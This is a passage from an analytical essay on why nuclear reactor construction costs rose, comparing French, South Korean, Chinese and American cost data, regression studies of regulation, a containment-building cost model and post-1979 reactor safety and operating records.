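A more serious weakness is that the method becomes unreliable towards the end of the programme. After 1990 EDF was completing only 0.1 to 0.2 gigawatts of construction a year. Because the method divides spending by this small figure, assigning a billion francs to the wrong year changes that year's estimate by 5,000 to 10,000 francs per kilowatt. Grubler averaged the years after 1990 to reduce the problem, but averaging cannot remove an error that is in the same direction every year.

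### Bigger reactors and a French design

EDF's first 34 reactors, of about 900 megawatts each, used an American design licensed from Westinghouse. The company refused to alter a series while building it. Its former chief executive Marcel Boiteux recalled that when an engineer had a clever idea, the answer was to file it for the next series, "but right now, we change nothing".

Each new series of French reactors usually cost more than the last. EDF moved to 1,300-megawatt reactors because it expected larger units to be cheaper per kilowatt, but more complicated building sites, longer construction and technical faults cancelled out the expected savings. French manufacturers wanted to replace American components with their own, and the CEA wanted to stop depending on the Westinghouse licence. This led to the N4, an entirely French reactor of about 1,450 megawatts. Its designers had put hot and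 cold pipes too close together, which strained the metal and led to a large leak in 1998. The new digital control system also caused major problems. All nine reactors that France exported were of the original 900-megawatt type.

Slow demand added to the cost. EDF had ordered far more capacity than France needed, and after 1981 it spread the remaining orders over more years to keep factories and skilled workers busy.

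Grubler blamed the rise in costs mainly on EDF's interest in scale, the manufacturers' in French components and the CEA's in technological leadership. He accepted that the new designs improved safety, but thought safety had never been a main reason for the design changes and that its influence on costs was "likely to be small". The official reasons for the N4 included the lessons of Three Mile Island as well as exports, but Grubler found it more plausible that the CEA wanted to recover the standing it had in the 1960s.

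Grubler's argument about safety is mostly about motives. But engineers who redesign a reactor for the sake of exports may still add expensive safety features, and he had no cost breakdown to show how much these cost.

Roger Pielke Jr., writing for AEI in June 2026, cites Grubler's 2010 journal article for the argument that each generation of reactors became more complex and added redundant safety systems. But the 2009 report gives safety only a minor role. *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, Grubler's 2012 case study, draws on the journal article and repeats the 2009 judgement almost word for word. The confusion may come from Grubler's discussion of the general complexity theory, which includes rising safety standards among its examples.

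### The auditors' figures

In 2012 the Court of Auditors, France's national audit agency, published construction costs for all 58 reactors, grouped in pairs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, compared Grubler's estimates with these costs and found them quite accurate for the early reactors but too high for the later ones. The overnight cost rose by about 50%, from €836 per kilowatt at Fessenheim, the first plant, to €1,251 at Civaux, the last (both in 2010 euros).

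The factor of 1.5 slightly understates the increase in cost, because Civaux was the cheaper of the two N4 plants. The other, Chooz, cost €1,635 per kilowatt, nearly twice as much as Fessenheim. Averages for each series give a fairer comparison. In the table, both cost columns set the first series' average to 100. The estimates from yearly spending come from Grubler's 2012 case study, and the auditors' column weights each pair of reactors by its capacity.

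| Series | Reactors | Approximate size (megawatts) | Cost estimated from yearly spending | Cost from the auditors' figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 112 | 122 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 133 | 129 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 141 | 146 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 171 | 139 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,450 | 271 | 165 |

The two columns agree fairly well for the first 42 reactors. They differ more in the last two series, as EDF's building programme wound down and the estimates became less reliable. The clearest example is the second reactor at Civaux, which Grubler estimated at about 20,200 francs per kilowatt, the highest cost in the programme. In the auditors' figures, Civaux is the cheaper N4 plant.

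French capacity doubled about four and a half times between the middle of the first series and the middle of the last. Over that span, the auditors' figures imply a learning rate of roughly −12%, and Grubler's estimates imply roughly −25%. Both rates are far less negative than the −115% that Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated for the United States.

Grubler has not accepted the correction. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the Court counted €73 billion of construction costs but left out another €10 billion for engineering, labour and preparations for operation. This omission understates the cost of French reactors. It may also understate how much costs rose, but that depends on which reactors the money went to, which the reply does not establish. If the Court left out the same share of costs for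 every series, the rise stays at 1.65-fold. If the whole €10 billion went to the four N4 reactors, which seems unlikely, the rise becomes 3.6-fold, close to Grubler's original result.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also used the auditors' figures to look for learning within a design. Reactor size, total experience and construction time had all increased together, so an ordinary regression could not separate their effects. They instead combined their variables into a few composite measures and worked back from these to an effect for each variable. Costs were about 1.2% higher for each reactor of any kind that EDF had already completed. They were about 0.5% lower for each completed reactor in the same size class, and about a further 0.6% lower for each one of the same type.

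This supports their claim of learning from standardization, but the savings were modest. Another reactor of the same type adds one to all three counts, so their effects on cost almost cancel. On these estimates, repeating a design kept costs about level, while changing it raised them. The raw figures show a similar pattern. At the nine French sites with a second pair of reactors of the same type as the first, the second pair cost 4 to 24% less at five sites and 1 to 12% more at the other four.

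In a later version of the analysis, *Revisiting the Nuclear Power Construction Costs Escalation Curse*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2013) included labour costs and found them to be an important driver of the rise. French wages had risen much faster than the general price index they used to adjust for inflation, so any project that needed thousands of workers, nuclear or not, would have become more expensive in real terms.

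### Reactors that ran better cost more

American studies could count a regulator's rules or fines. This was hardly possible in France, because its independent regulator dates only from 2006. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque instead used two measures of how well each plant had run over its lifetime: the share of possible output lost to unplanned problems, which averaged about 7%, and the number of automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which averaged about 0.8.

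The reactors that did better on these measures had cost more to build. One fewer automatic shutdown per 7,000 hours was associated with a construction cost about 29% higher, and a one-percentage-point reduction in lost output with a cost about 4% higher. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) conclude in the summary of their published article, *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, that higher safety levels helped explain the rise in French costs, which goes further than Grubler did.

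The result is suggestive, but it does not measure the cost of safety requirements. Unplanned losses can come from a faulty turbine as well as a safety problem, and EDF had reason to pay for reliability even without concern about accidents, because a plant earns nothing while it is shut down. The best-performing units also tended to be the latest of their type, and may have run better because EDF had experience with the design. In an ordinary regression with the same variables, neither measure had a statistically significant effect.

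Nobody has measured how much safety requirements contributed to the rise in French costs. Still, costs rose in France without aggressive regulators, which suggests that negative learning doesn't require them.

### South Korea and the seven-country study

In 2016, Jessica Lovering and Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute and Arthur Yip of Carnegie Mellon University published a study that looked beyond France and the United States. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs rose much less in most countries than in the United States, and they fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

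AEI gives the Korean figures from their data, in 2010 dollars. Kori-1, an imported Westinghouse reactor begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt. Costs then fell for 25 years, to $1,690 for two reactors begun in 1997. Four larger reactors begun between 2008 and 2013 cost $1,762 to $2,061. They took 72 to 79 months to build, up from 50 to 58, partly because of a 2012 scandal over the certification of parts.

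South Korea skipped small demonstration plants and started with large foreign reactors. In 1984 it launched a programme to settle on one standard design and build it repeatedly. A single utility designs, builds, owns and operates all the plants, so what one crew learns has a good chance of reaching the next.

Japan is a weaker example than it may seem. Its first reactor cost about $12,400 per kilowatt and an early British import cost about $6,500, while later reactors begun up to the late 1970s cost between $1,300 and $2,400. But the first reactor had a capacity of only 10 megawatts and cost only about $124 million in total, and almost any full-sized reactor would cost less per kilowatt. From the 1980s to 2004, Japan's new reactors cost between $2,200 and $5,700 per kilowatt. Excluding the demonstration plants, Japanese costs rose too. In *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering*, an interview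 by Reimers (2016), Lovering listed Japan, the United States, Germany and Canada among the countries with rising costs.

### The critics reply

One of Koomey and colleagues' main complaints was that the seven-country study included demonstration plants in its cost history. Early American reactors of a few tens of megawatts got cheaper during the 1950s and early 1960s, but Koomey and colleagues saw little relevance in this for builders of 1,000-megawatt reactors after 1970. They pointed out that only South Korea showed a clear decline in costs from the 1970s onwards, and that its figures came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been independently audited.

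Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues made similar points in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, and also noticed that the number of Korean reactors varied between 24 and 28 in different parts of the study. The study was supposed to cover only completed reactors, and South Korea had 24 of them in 2014, so they suspected that the utility had supplied estimates for the rest. They were almost certainly right, since a reactor begun in 2013 that took at least 72 months could not have opened before 2019, three years after the study appeared. The problem affects the newest reactors, but the fall from $3,500 to $1,690 happened in plants that were long finished.

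Both groups also objected to the use of overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. Gilbert and colleagues put interest at an average of 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor, and they regard long construction and heavy financing as part of the technology. Lovering told Reimers that financing differs so much between countries such as South Korea and Germany that including it would hide the trends the study was trying to find. In the United States, costs had risen even after correcting for longer construction.

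Both sides have a point, but counting interest during construction makes little difference in South Korea. At 7% interest, slower construction adds about 7% to the cost of the newest reactors compared with the previous group, far too little to cancel the long decline in costs.

Gilbert and colleagues put more weight on cost overruns. In a set of 180 reactors from seven countries, more than 97% went over budget, and the average overrun was 117%, compared with 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar plants. Overruns this large are a problem for anyone financing a reactor, but they are not evidence of negative learning. If a utility budgets $1 billion for every reactor and every reactor costs $2 billion, each one is 100% over budget and the learning rate is zero. Lovering also objected that one of the critics' datasets included only one British plant, by far the most expensive in the country.

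Koomey and colleagues had also complained that the data had not been released. The Breakthrough Institute now offers them for download, so others can check the calculations but not the Korean utility's accounts. The 2012 scandal is another reason for caution, because if some certificates for parts were unreliable, the utility may not have received all the quality control that a reactor's price is supposed to include.

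The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Lovering and her co-authors wrote that nuclear power has no single learning rate and that costs depend on national institutions. Koomey and colleagues quoted that passage because they thought it undermined the study's worldwide charts. Neither side disputed that costs had risen in most of the seven countries, but they disagreed about whether one favourable case, with imperfect data, was enough to show that the rise could be avoided.

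Lovering also suggested why new safety knowledge may have cost less in France than in the United States. When the Chernobyl reactor in the Soviet Union exploded in 1986, EDF had many reactors under construction, but they shared a few designs, so its engineers could develop a small set of changes and apply them everywhere. After Three Mile Island, American utilities had to work out separate solutions for plants that all differed. However, a fault in a shared design affects every reactor that uses it, and EDF had to retrofit the lids of its reactor vessels across whole series. Even so, Grubler found that French operating costs stayed flat from 1984, at about 0.13 francs per kilowatt-hour.

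### China's cheaper parts

China is a second favourable case. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in a *Nature* comment article, *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, that overnight costs there had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed largely stable since. They found that costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France from roughly the 1960s to the 2000s. China had 58 operating reactors in 2024 and usually takes five to six years to build one.

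No audited Chinese cost data exist. In the seminar talk *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu described collecting figures from news reports, yearbooks, interviews and the environmental assessments that companies must file, which usually state the total investment. Liu tried to use final costs rather than budgets. The choice matters because the final cost at Taishan, which has two very large French-designed reactors, was 70% above the original plan. Liu removed interest to get overnight costs, assuming a rate of 3.5% because state-owned nuclear companies borrow at about 3 to 4%.

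The cost figures are still rough. AEI, using the same team's data, puts the newest Chinese-designed reactors at about $1,300 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Liu gave a current range of $1,800 to $2,500, which is higher even after allowing for inflation. Both estimates are far below the roughly $5,180 that AEI gives for Daya Bay, which was built with imported French technology from 1987.

Liu and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to Chinese companies replacing foreign suppliers. At first China imported whole reactors, and Chinese firms did the civil engineering and made only the simpler parts. Between 2005 and 2010, Chinese manufacturers took on more difficult, safety-critical components. Some Chinese tubes, cranes and pumps cost half as much as imported ones. Chinese plants that awarded a larger share of their contract value to domestic firms cost less per kilowatt.

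In the two-factor model, replacing imports with domestic supplies lowers the cost of each piece of work without changing the amount of work. The savings stop growing once every import has been replaced. If everything in a plant costs half as much from a domestic supplier, replacing every import halves the total cost. This could explain why Chinese costs fell and then levelled off, although the timing doesn't fit perfectly, since the companies were still replacing imports of the most complex parts after the early 2000s. A correlation with domestic content could also reflect other changes over the same years, such as experience with particular designs.

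Surprisingly, Liu found little sign of ordinary learning by doing. For one of the two main domestic reactor models, cost did not fall significantly with the number built. For the other it fell somewhat, but the builders were also replacing imports and putting more reactors on each site. Liu then looked at construction times, which are more reliable than costs. Firms that put up the buildings got faster with experience. Firms that installed the equipment got slower, which Liu attributes to equipment that varied between models and became more complicated over time. (Liu calls this "negative learning", though here it refers to time and not to cost.)

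The article in *Nature* also credits stable regulation, cheap state loans, guaranteed electricity prices and central coordination of designs. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison between plants tests only domestic content. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, China raised its safety standards and turned to newer French, American and domestic designs. The first reactors of these types cost more and took longer to build. It is unclear how much of the extra cost paid for safety, because the designs were new and some of the reactors relied on foreign suppliers. Most of the plants already under construction at the time of the accident used older domestic designs and still cost fairly little to build.

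### Is there a general rule?

In 2009 Grubler wrote that costs had risen in every country with a significant nuclear programme. South Korea and China refute that as a general rule, unless the data are very badly wrong. Korea's newest reactors would have cost as much as its first only if their true costs were at least about 70% higher than reported. Errors that large would be hard to miss, but they remain possible because the accounts are unaudited.

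Negative learning can therefore be avoided, but how is less clear. In *Four Ways to Scale Up*, Flyvbjerg (2021) gives the most general answer, which is to build something small and repeatable. The main example is a programme to build 20,000 schools and classrooms in Nepal from three basic designs. Builders could apply what they learned on one school to the next, which they could not do on a single enormous project. French and Korean experience broadly supports this. In China, however, the second reactor of a pair took about as long to build as the first, even though the two were roughly identical. Liu attributes this to companies hurrying to finish the first reactor so that it can start earning money.

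South Korea and China also had the advantage of starting late. Lovering described the United States and France as early adopters that had to find out for themselves what worked. By the time China began building large numbers of reactors, other countries had already discovered many of the hazards, so designers could include the necessary safeguards from the start. A latecomer may therefore need a lot of safety work at first but add little from one reactor to the next.

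If safety requirements add the same percentage of work to every reactor, costs can still fall with experience. Suppose the requirements add 40% to the work, while production knowledge makes each piece of work 20% cheaper every time output doubles. The first reactor costs 140 instead of 100, and the eighth costs 72 instead of 51. The learning rate is 20% with or without the requirements, but every buyer pays 40% more because of them.

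## Separating the effect of safety rules from other causes, 1978 to 2026

Cost data from South Korea and China suggest that reactor costs do not have to rise with experience, but they don't explain why American costs rose or how much of that rise safety requirements caused. Economists first tried to measure the effect of safety requirements with *regression*, a statistical method that estimates how cost changes with one factor while the others stay the same. It can estimate how much a later start added to the cost, or how much a more experienced builder saved, if the data include enough reactors of different sizes, places and dates.

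Mooz (1978) analysed 39 American reactors for RAND in *Cost analysis of light water reactor power plants*. Martin Zimmerman (1982) studied 41 plants completed between 1968 and 1980. The US Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covered 67 reactors begun between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Two of its contributors, Cantor and Hewlett (1988), studied plants from 1966 to 1986 in *The economics of nuclear power*.

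| Study | Stand-in for regulation | Rise in real cost, other factors equal | Did the builder's own experience lower costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mooz | Date of the construction permit | About $140 per kilowatt a year | Yes, by about 10% per doubling |
| Zimmerman | Date the utility announced the plant | 11% or 18% a year | Yes |
| Energy Information Administration | Date construction started | 9% a year | Yes, where the utility managed construction itself |
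| Cantor and Hewlett | Date construction started | 11% a year | Yes, where the utility managed construction itself |

All four studies found that newer reactors cost more than otherwise similar older ones, and that at least some builders' costs fell with experience. The two-factor model predicts this pattern, but the studies are much stronger evidence that experience lowered costs than that safety rules raised them.

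Mooz measured experience by how many reactors a plant's *architect-engineer*, the firm that designs the plant around the reactor, had already built. Each doubling of that number lowered the cost by about $50 per kilowatt, in 1976 dollars. Each year before a plant got its construction permit added about $140. An architect-engineer that went from two reactors to sixteen therefore saved about $150 per kilowatt, but thirteen months of rising costs cancelled the saving. Mooz found no sign that industry-wide experience lowered costs.

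Komanoff's 1981 book contains a similar regression, on 46 reactors, in the same mathematical form as a learning curve:

cost per kilowatt ∝ N^0.577 × n^(−0.105)

Here N is the industry's cumulative reactor capacity, and n is the number of reactors that the plant's architect-engineer had built. Doubling n lowers the cost by 7%, and doubling N raises it by 49%. If both double, the cost rises by 39%. Komanoff attributed the exponent on N to regulation, which he expected to grow with the industry.

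Hours of work are more direct evidence of production knowledge. The Energy Information Administration reports that United Engineers & Constructors, the firm behind the government's cost forecasts, examined plants licensed in 1982 or later. The firm found that the second reactor on a site often took about 20% fewer hours for each unit of material installed, which matches Wright's rate for airplanes. So American crews learned to do the same work faster, at least when they could repeat it in the same place soon afterwards.

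Utilities did not always benefit from their builders' experience. The Energy Information Administration measured that experience in three ways: reactors completed, years spent building them, and a running total of how much of each reactor the builder had finished. Costs did not fall as outside contractors gained experience. Utilities that managed their own construction paid about 35% less initially, and their costs fell further as they gained experience. Zimmerman suggested that experienced contractors may have kept their savings as profit, while regulated utilities had to pass theirs on to customers. If so, a learning curve based on what utilities paid would understate how much builders had learned.

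The agency warned that its 35% figure came mainly from two companies, Duke Power and Commonwealth Edison, which may have been good at building plants for other reasons. Komanoff had instead found higher costs at plants that utilities designed and built themselves, but only six of his 46 reactors were in this group.

### Dates in place of rules

None of the four studies measured regulation directly. The Energy Information Administration tested a weighted count of regulations and the size of the nuclear industry as alternatives to the construction start date. Neither predicted costs better than the date did, because all three increased together over time.

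Like any time trend, the start date also reflects changes other than safety rules. Construction workers were becoming less productive across the country, which makes the rules look more expensive than they were, while the industry's growing experience makes them look cheaper. The agency could not separate these effects, so its figure of 9% a year is the net result after they partly offset each other.

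Zimmerman tried to separate the effect of calendar time from that of industry-wide experience by including a measure of each in his analysis. After accounting for experience, he found that costs rose 11% a year when he measured experience in completed reactors, and 18% a year when he measured it in years of construction. Both estimates come from the same 41 plants, but over ten years they imply a 2.8-fold and a 5.2-fold increase, respectively.

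Safety knowledge also grows unevenly. Engineers learned a lot within weeks of the Browns Ferry fire and the accident at Three Mile Island, but a time trend spreads those lessons evenly over the years before and after.

Another problem is that the start date reflects only the rules in force when construction began. Later changes affect the cost mainly by prolonging construction. The Energy Information Administration found that a 1% longer construction period was associated with a 1.2% higher overnight cost. The agency treated long construction as a sign of factors it could not measure, such as redesign, idle crews, low morale and rules that changed while the plant was being built. Duration alone should have little effect on overnight cost, which excludes interest, because ten workers for one year should cost about the same as five workers for two.

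These two effects account for most of the rise in cost between the plants begun in 1968–69 and those begun in 1972–73. Average overnight cost rose 78%, from $1,062 to $1,891 per kilowatt. Four years at 9.2% a year give an increase of 42%, and the lengthening of construction from 107 to 131 months adds another 28%. Compounded, they give 82%, close to the actual rise even without allowing for size or region. So roughly two-fifths of the increase came with longer construction, where the effects of new rules and bad management are hardest to separate.

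Case studies help a little to separate these causes. The consulting firm Applied Decision Analysis studied individual plants and found an average construction delay of 43 months. It attributed 53% of the delay to redesign and rework, and 22% to utilities that slowed construction on purpose. But the total for rework includes both work redone to meet new rules and work redone because of engineers' mistakes.

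Other economists replaced the date with a measure of the rules. Soon Paik and William Schriver weighted each regulation by its effect on costs and schedules. They estimated that costs rose 55% between plants begun in 1967 and those begun in 1974, and would have risen 69% without design experience and larger reactors. The weights are a weakness because they already include someone's judgement of how expensive each rule was.

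*Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform* (Canterbery, 1996) counted the rules in force and found that each 10% increase in their number was associated with an 11% higher overnight cost. Komanoff's count of regulatory guides grew almost sevenfold between 1971 and 1978. If the same relationship applied to guides, costs would have risen about eightfold, but they rose 2.4-fold. The comparison is a bit unfair because the two counts cover different documents, but it shows how much the estimated effect depends on what an analyst counts as a rule.

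Canterbery also objected to treating the cost of regulation as waste. To the extent that stricter rules raised the price of a reactor, they made its owner pay for risks that the public would otherwise have borne. On this view, part of the rise was a cost that had existed from the start but that earlier reactor prices had left out.

### Rising costs within one design

American utilities kept ordering different reactor designs, so the industry's average cost could rise even if each design got cheaper with repetition. Eash-Gates and colleagues sorted the 107 plants in their study by design to check whether this explained the industry's learning rate of −115%.

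Four standard designs had more than 8 gigawatts of installed capacity. According to guidelines from the Generation IV International Forum, a body that works on new reactors, costs should fall by 6% with each doubling of capacity after that point. Costs rose for all four designs. The first plant was the cheapest in three of them and among the cheapest in the fourth.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, by contrast, found that standardization lowered construction costs in the United States and France. The two results are compatible because Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel tried to hold other influences constant, while Eash-Gates and colleagues tracked what each design actually cost over time. For example, if each doubling of the number of plants built lowers costs by 10%, and everything else raises them by 9.2% a year, a builder might take six years to go from the first plant to the fourth. Experience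 would lower the fourth plant's cost by 19%, but it would still cost 37% more than the first, so a utility that looked only at the bills would see no sign of learning.

Plants of the same design shared a reactor model, but the buildings, pipes and cables around it could differ a good deal. The four upward curves are therefore evidence that building a design again does not automatically bring savings, but they do not show that repetition was useless.

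Eash-Gates and colleagues then used the Department of Energy's cost database to study one type of plant, built around a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops, from 1976 to 1987. They divided the increase in its overnight cost among 61 accounts. Indirect costs made up 72% of the increase, although the reactor model had stayed the same. The main items were engineering offices, site supervisors, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes.

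In 1988 the database's compilers offered their own explanation, citing the growing number of safety regulations and standards, owners' and designers' reactions to them, and drawings that reached the site too late. They also described crews redoing finished work, engineers having to make extremely precise calculations, and managers preoccupied with inspections, and they thought all this had damaged morale. Safety requirements probably contributed to most of these problems, but the compilers gave no figures for any of them. The 72% is not the share due to safety, since payroll taxes also rise when a badly organised site needs twice as many workers.

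Work on site also slowed. Eash-Gates and colleagues measured productivity as the volume of steel or concrete installed per hour of labour. It fell by about 14% in American construction generally over the period they studied, and five to six times as fast on nuclear sites, with a steep drop there between 1979 and 1980. The timing points to Three Mile Island as a cause, although the 1980 survey of craft workers suggests that poor management also contributed.

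The decline continued long after those years. At Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, the two most recent American projects in the study, crews installed steel three to four times more slowly and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume.

### Costs of the containment building

To get closer to the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues built a cost model of the containment building, the airtight structure of steel and concrete around the reactor. It is the largest structure in the plant that has to meet nuclear safety standards, and its simple shape let them take dimensions from published drawings. For each material, the cost per watt of plant capacity is

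(V / Q) × (f × p + w / v)

where V is the volume of the structure and Q the plant's electrical output. The material fills a fraction f of the volume and has a price p. Workers earn an hourly wage w and install a volume v in an hour. In an invented case, a worker who earns $60 an hour and places half a cubic metre in that time adds $120 to the cost of each cubic metre. If the pace halves, the labour cost doubles to $240, even though the wall, the wage and the price of concrete are the same.

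When several of these quantities change at once, their effects overlap, and the model uses logarithms to divide the increase between them. Suppose a wall becomes twice as thick while each cubic metre becomes 50% more expensive, raising the wall's cost from $100 to $300. The logarithm of 2 is about 63% of the logarithm of 3, so the model attributes 63% of the $200 increase, or $126, to thickness and the other $74 to the higher cost per cubic metre.

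The cost of materials and labour for the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About a fifth of the increase came before 1987. The building's dimensions had not changed by then, but crews were installing steel 40% more slowly and concrete 50% more slowly. Steel contributed more to the cost than concrete because steelworkers earned higher wages.

The other four-fifths came after 1987, mostly from a new design. In older plants of this type, a thin steel liner against the inside of the concrete wall keeps gas from escaping, and the steel and concrete resist pressure together. Westinghouse's AP1000, the reactor at Vogtle, uses *passive cooling*, which relies on natural forces instead of quick action by operators. In an accident, heat passes through the steel, and air rising between the steel and the concrete carries it away.

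To make room for the air, Westinghouse had to separate the two layers. Without support from the concrete, the steel had to withstand the pressure of an accident by itself, so the shell had to be five times as thick. The thicker shell accounted for about 70% of the cost increase after 1987. The concrete building also had to stand on its own. The new arrangement allowed cheaper steel and faster assembly of the shell, but these savings didn't cover the cost of the extra material. To keep the cost at its 1987 level, crews would have had to install steel and reinforcing bars about ten times as fast.

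A more expensive containment building does not necessarily make the whole plant more expensive. If a passive design needs fewer pumps or less backup power, savings in parts of the plant that the model leaves out offset some of the extra cost.

### What the 30% refers to

Eash-Gates and colleagues next assigned each change to a broader cause, using patents, journal papers and accounts of construction. About 30% of the increase between 1976 and 2017 came from what they call "process interference, safety", in which inspections and quality checks delay work on site. Another 30% or so came from research and redesign.

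The paper attributes most of the remaining 40% to "worsening despite doing", a decline in workers' performance that practice failed to prevent, for example because of low morale. It avoids the term "negative learning" here because building itself did not cause the decline. A crew might get better at pouring concrete and still pour less of it in a day because it had to wait for materials.

The first figure, 30%, is a share of the rise in the direct cost of only the containment building, which made up 3 to 4% of a nuclear plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. If a plant cost 100 in 1976 and its containment cost 3.5, doubling the containment's cost adds 3.5, and 30% of that is about 1. In the model, safety checks on the site therefore account for an increase of about 1% of the plant's original cost. The effect on the whole plant must have been much larger, but a model of one building cannot show how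 large.

Even for the containment building, the 30% excludes some of the effect of safety requirements. Passive cooling is partly a safety feature, but the thicker shell is counted as research and redesign because Westinghouse also wanted a plant that was simpler and easier to build. That category also includes some of the on-site slowdown caused by quality-assurance programmes, which companies had developed to satisfy the regulator. Rule changes during construction may also have damaged morale, which would be counted under "worsening despite doing".

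The estimate could also be too high. Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed the slower work of 1976–87 to all three causes at once, but a record of hours and cubic metres does not show why a crew was slow. Some of the time they attributed to inspections may have been lost to poor planning.

The thicker shell accounts for about 70% of four-fifths of the increase, or 56% of the total, yet the whole category of research and redesign accounts for only 30%. This is probably because the 30% is a net figure, after subtracting savings from cheaper steel and faster assembly in the same category. The 56% figure is the better measure of how much the new design added before those savings.

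### Who caused the overruns

A company's accounts record who was paid for an expense, but someone else may have caused it. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, give the example of a reactor vendor that sends a factory a faulty drawing. The factory loses time while the vendor corrects it, the construction crews wait for the part, and the lenders collect more interest. The owner pays all of them for the extra time, including the vendor.

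Forsyth and colleagues tried to divide cost overruns among five groups: equipment suppliers, construction subcontractors, the design and management team, lenders and the regulator. They used two versions of the same 1,144-megawatt reactor from the Department of Energy's database, both for plants that entered service in 1987. The typical version cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months to build. The other, which reflects the better-run projects, cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months. With financing included, the gap is $1.31 billion, and they treat all of it as overrun.

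In their model, rework caused 47.7% of the overrun, low productivity 30.1%, extra financing 18.2% and late supplies 4.0%. They attribute to the regulator 36.1% of the cost of rework, or about 17% of the whole overrun.

The share attributed to the regulator depends heavily on the assumptions. Forsyth and colleagues start from a total amount of rework, choose how competent the architect-engineer and the subcontractors were, and attribute the rest to designs that were incomplete when construction began. They then assume that the regulator caused the incomplete designs. If the architect-engineer had caused only half as much rework as they assume, the regulator's share of rework would rise from 36% to about 58%, with no new evidence about the regulator. The share could also be too high, since some utilities probably hurried to start building before the drawings were ready, and the model attributes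 the resulting rework to the regulator as well.

The productivity estimate also uses a figure from another project. It assumes that crews at the typical plant worked at 75% of the pace of crews at the better one, based on data from Vogtle in 2020–21.

More importantly, the comparison leaves out most of what safety requirements cost. Both versions of the reactor had to satisfy the federal rules of the 1980s, so the $1.46 billion already includes the cost of meeting them. The two versions do show that a good builder could meet those rules for 42% less than a typical one. Forsyth and colleagues cite the compilers of the database, who blamed most of the increase in costs from 1976 to 1987 on "accountability type requirements" such as reviews, verification, inspection and testing. This is the strongest statement in favour of the safety explanation from people who knew the accounts well, though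 some of those checks would have served to control costs and schedules.

### Why there may be no single share

Regressions can estimate the effect of a builder's own experience fairly well, because experienced and inexperienced firms were building in the same years. Federal safety rules, however, applied to all of them from the same date. To estimate the effect of the rules the same way, an economist would need similar reactors built at the same time under different rules, but the United States had only one nuclear regulator. Comparing reactors with coal plants, as Komanoff did, is only a partial substitute, because it does not separate the rules from other causes specific to reactors, such as their growing size.

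Engineering models have a different weakness. They can show that a shell became thicker or a crew worked more slowly, and how much each change cost, but finding out why the crew slowed down requires studying the site's history. The Energy Information Administration recommended detailed studies of this kind in 1986 to trace each redesign and piece of rework to its cause. Canterbery later made a similar point about plants where workers had to tear out and rebuild faulty sections, since poor management may have caused more of that expense than the regulator did.

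Perfect records might still not give a single answer, because rules and management affect each other. Suppose a plant costs 100 with stable rules and good managers. Either changing the rules or hiring poor managers would raise the cost to 120, but doing both would raise it to 180, because rule changes are harder to carry out when nobody is sure which drawings are current. Keeping the rules stable would then save 60 of the extra 80, or 75%, and so would replacing the managers. The industry and the regulator could each truthfully blame the other for three-quarters of the increase. An analyst can make the shares add up to 100%, as the logarithms in the containment model do, but the division of the overlap then depends on the formula rather than on anything that happened at the plant.

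## What the added safeguards did for reactor safety and operation, 1979 to 2026

Since Three Mile Island, American reactors have broken down less often and produced more electricity. It is harder to show how much of this improvement came from the safety requirements that made reactors so expensive.

The most common measure of day-to-day safety is the number of emergency shutdowns, or *scrams*. When something malfunctions, control rods move quickly into the reactor's core and stop the chain reaction. This protects the reactor, but the sudden change in temperature and pressure strains its equipment and may cause another fault. American reactors had 285 unplanned shutdowns in 1988 and 48 in 2019, according to *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. *Initiating Event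 Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) lists 46, 42 and 41 for the next three years. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a compilation of NRC reports, lists 19 for 2026 as of 10 November.

Reactors also run for more of the year. A plant's *capacity factor* is the electricity it produces as a percentage of what it would produce at full power all year. The shutdown counts in the table come from the Nuclear Energy Institute, and the capacity factors come from the Institute and the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2012).

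| Year | Unplanned shutdowns, all US reactors | Average capacity factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | – | 64.5% |
| 1980 | – | 56.3% |
| 1985 | – | 58.0% |
| 1990 | 225 | 66.0% |
| 1995 | 157 | 77.4% |
| 2018 | 44 | 93.4% |

The capacity factor fell after the accident and took about a decade to recover. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment because it made safety regulation much stricter without warning. The average refuelling outage grew from 8 weeks to more than 14, so the new requirements probably reduced reactors' electricity output at first.

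### A risk too small to observe

Shutdowns are only a rough guide to the risk of a serious accident. The NRC and the industry estimate that risk as the *core-damage frequency*, the chance per year that a reactor's fuel overheats and is damaged. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, then estimate how often each one happens and how likely the safeguards against it are to fail.

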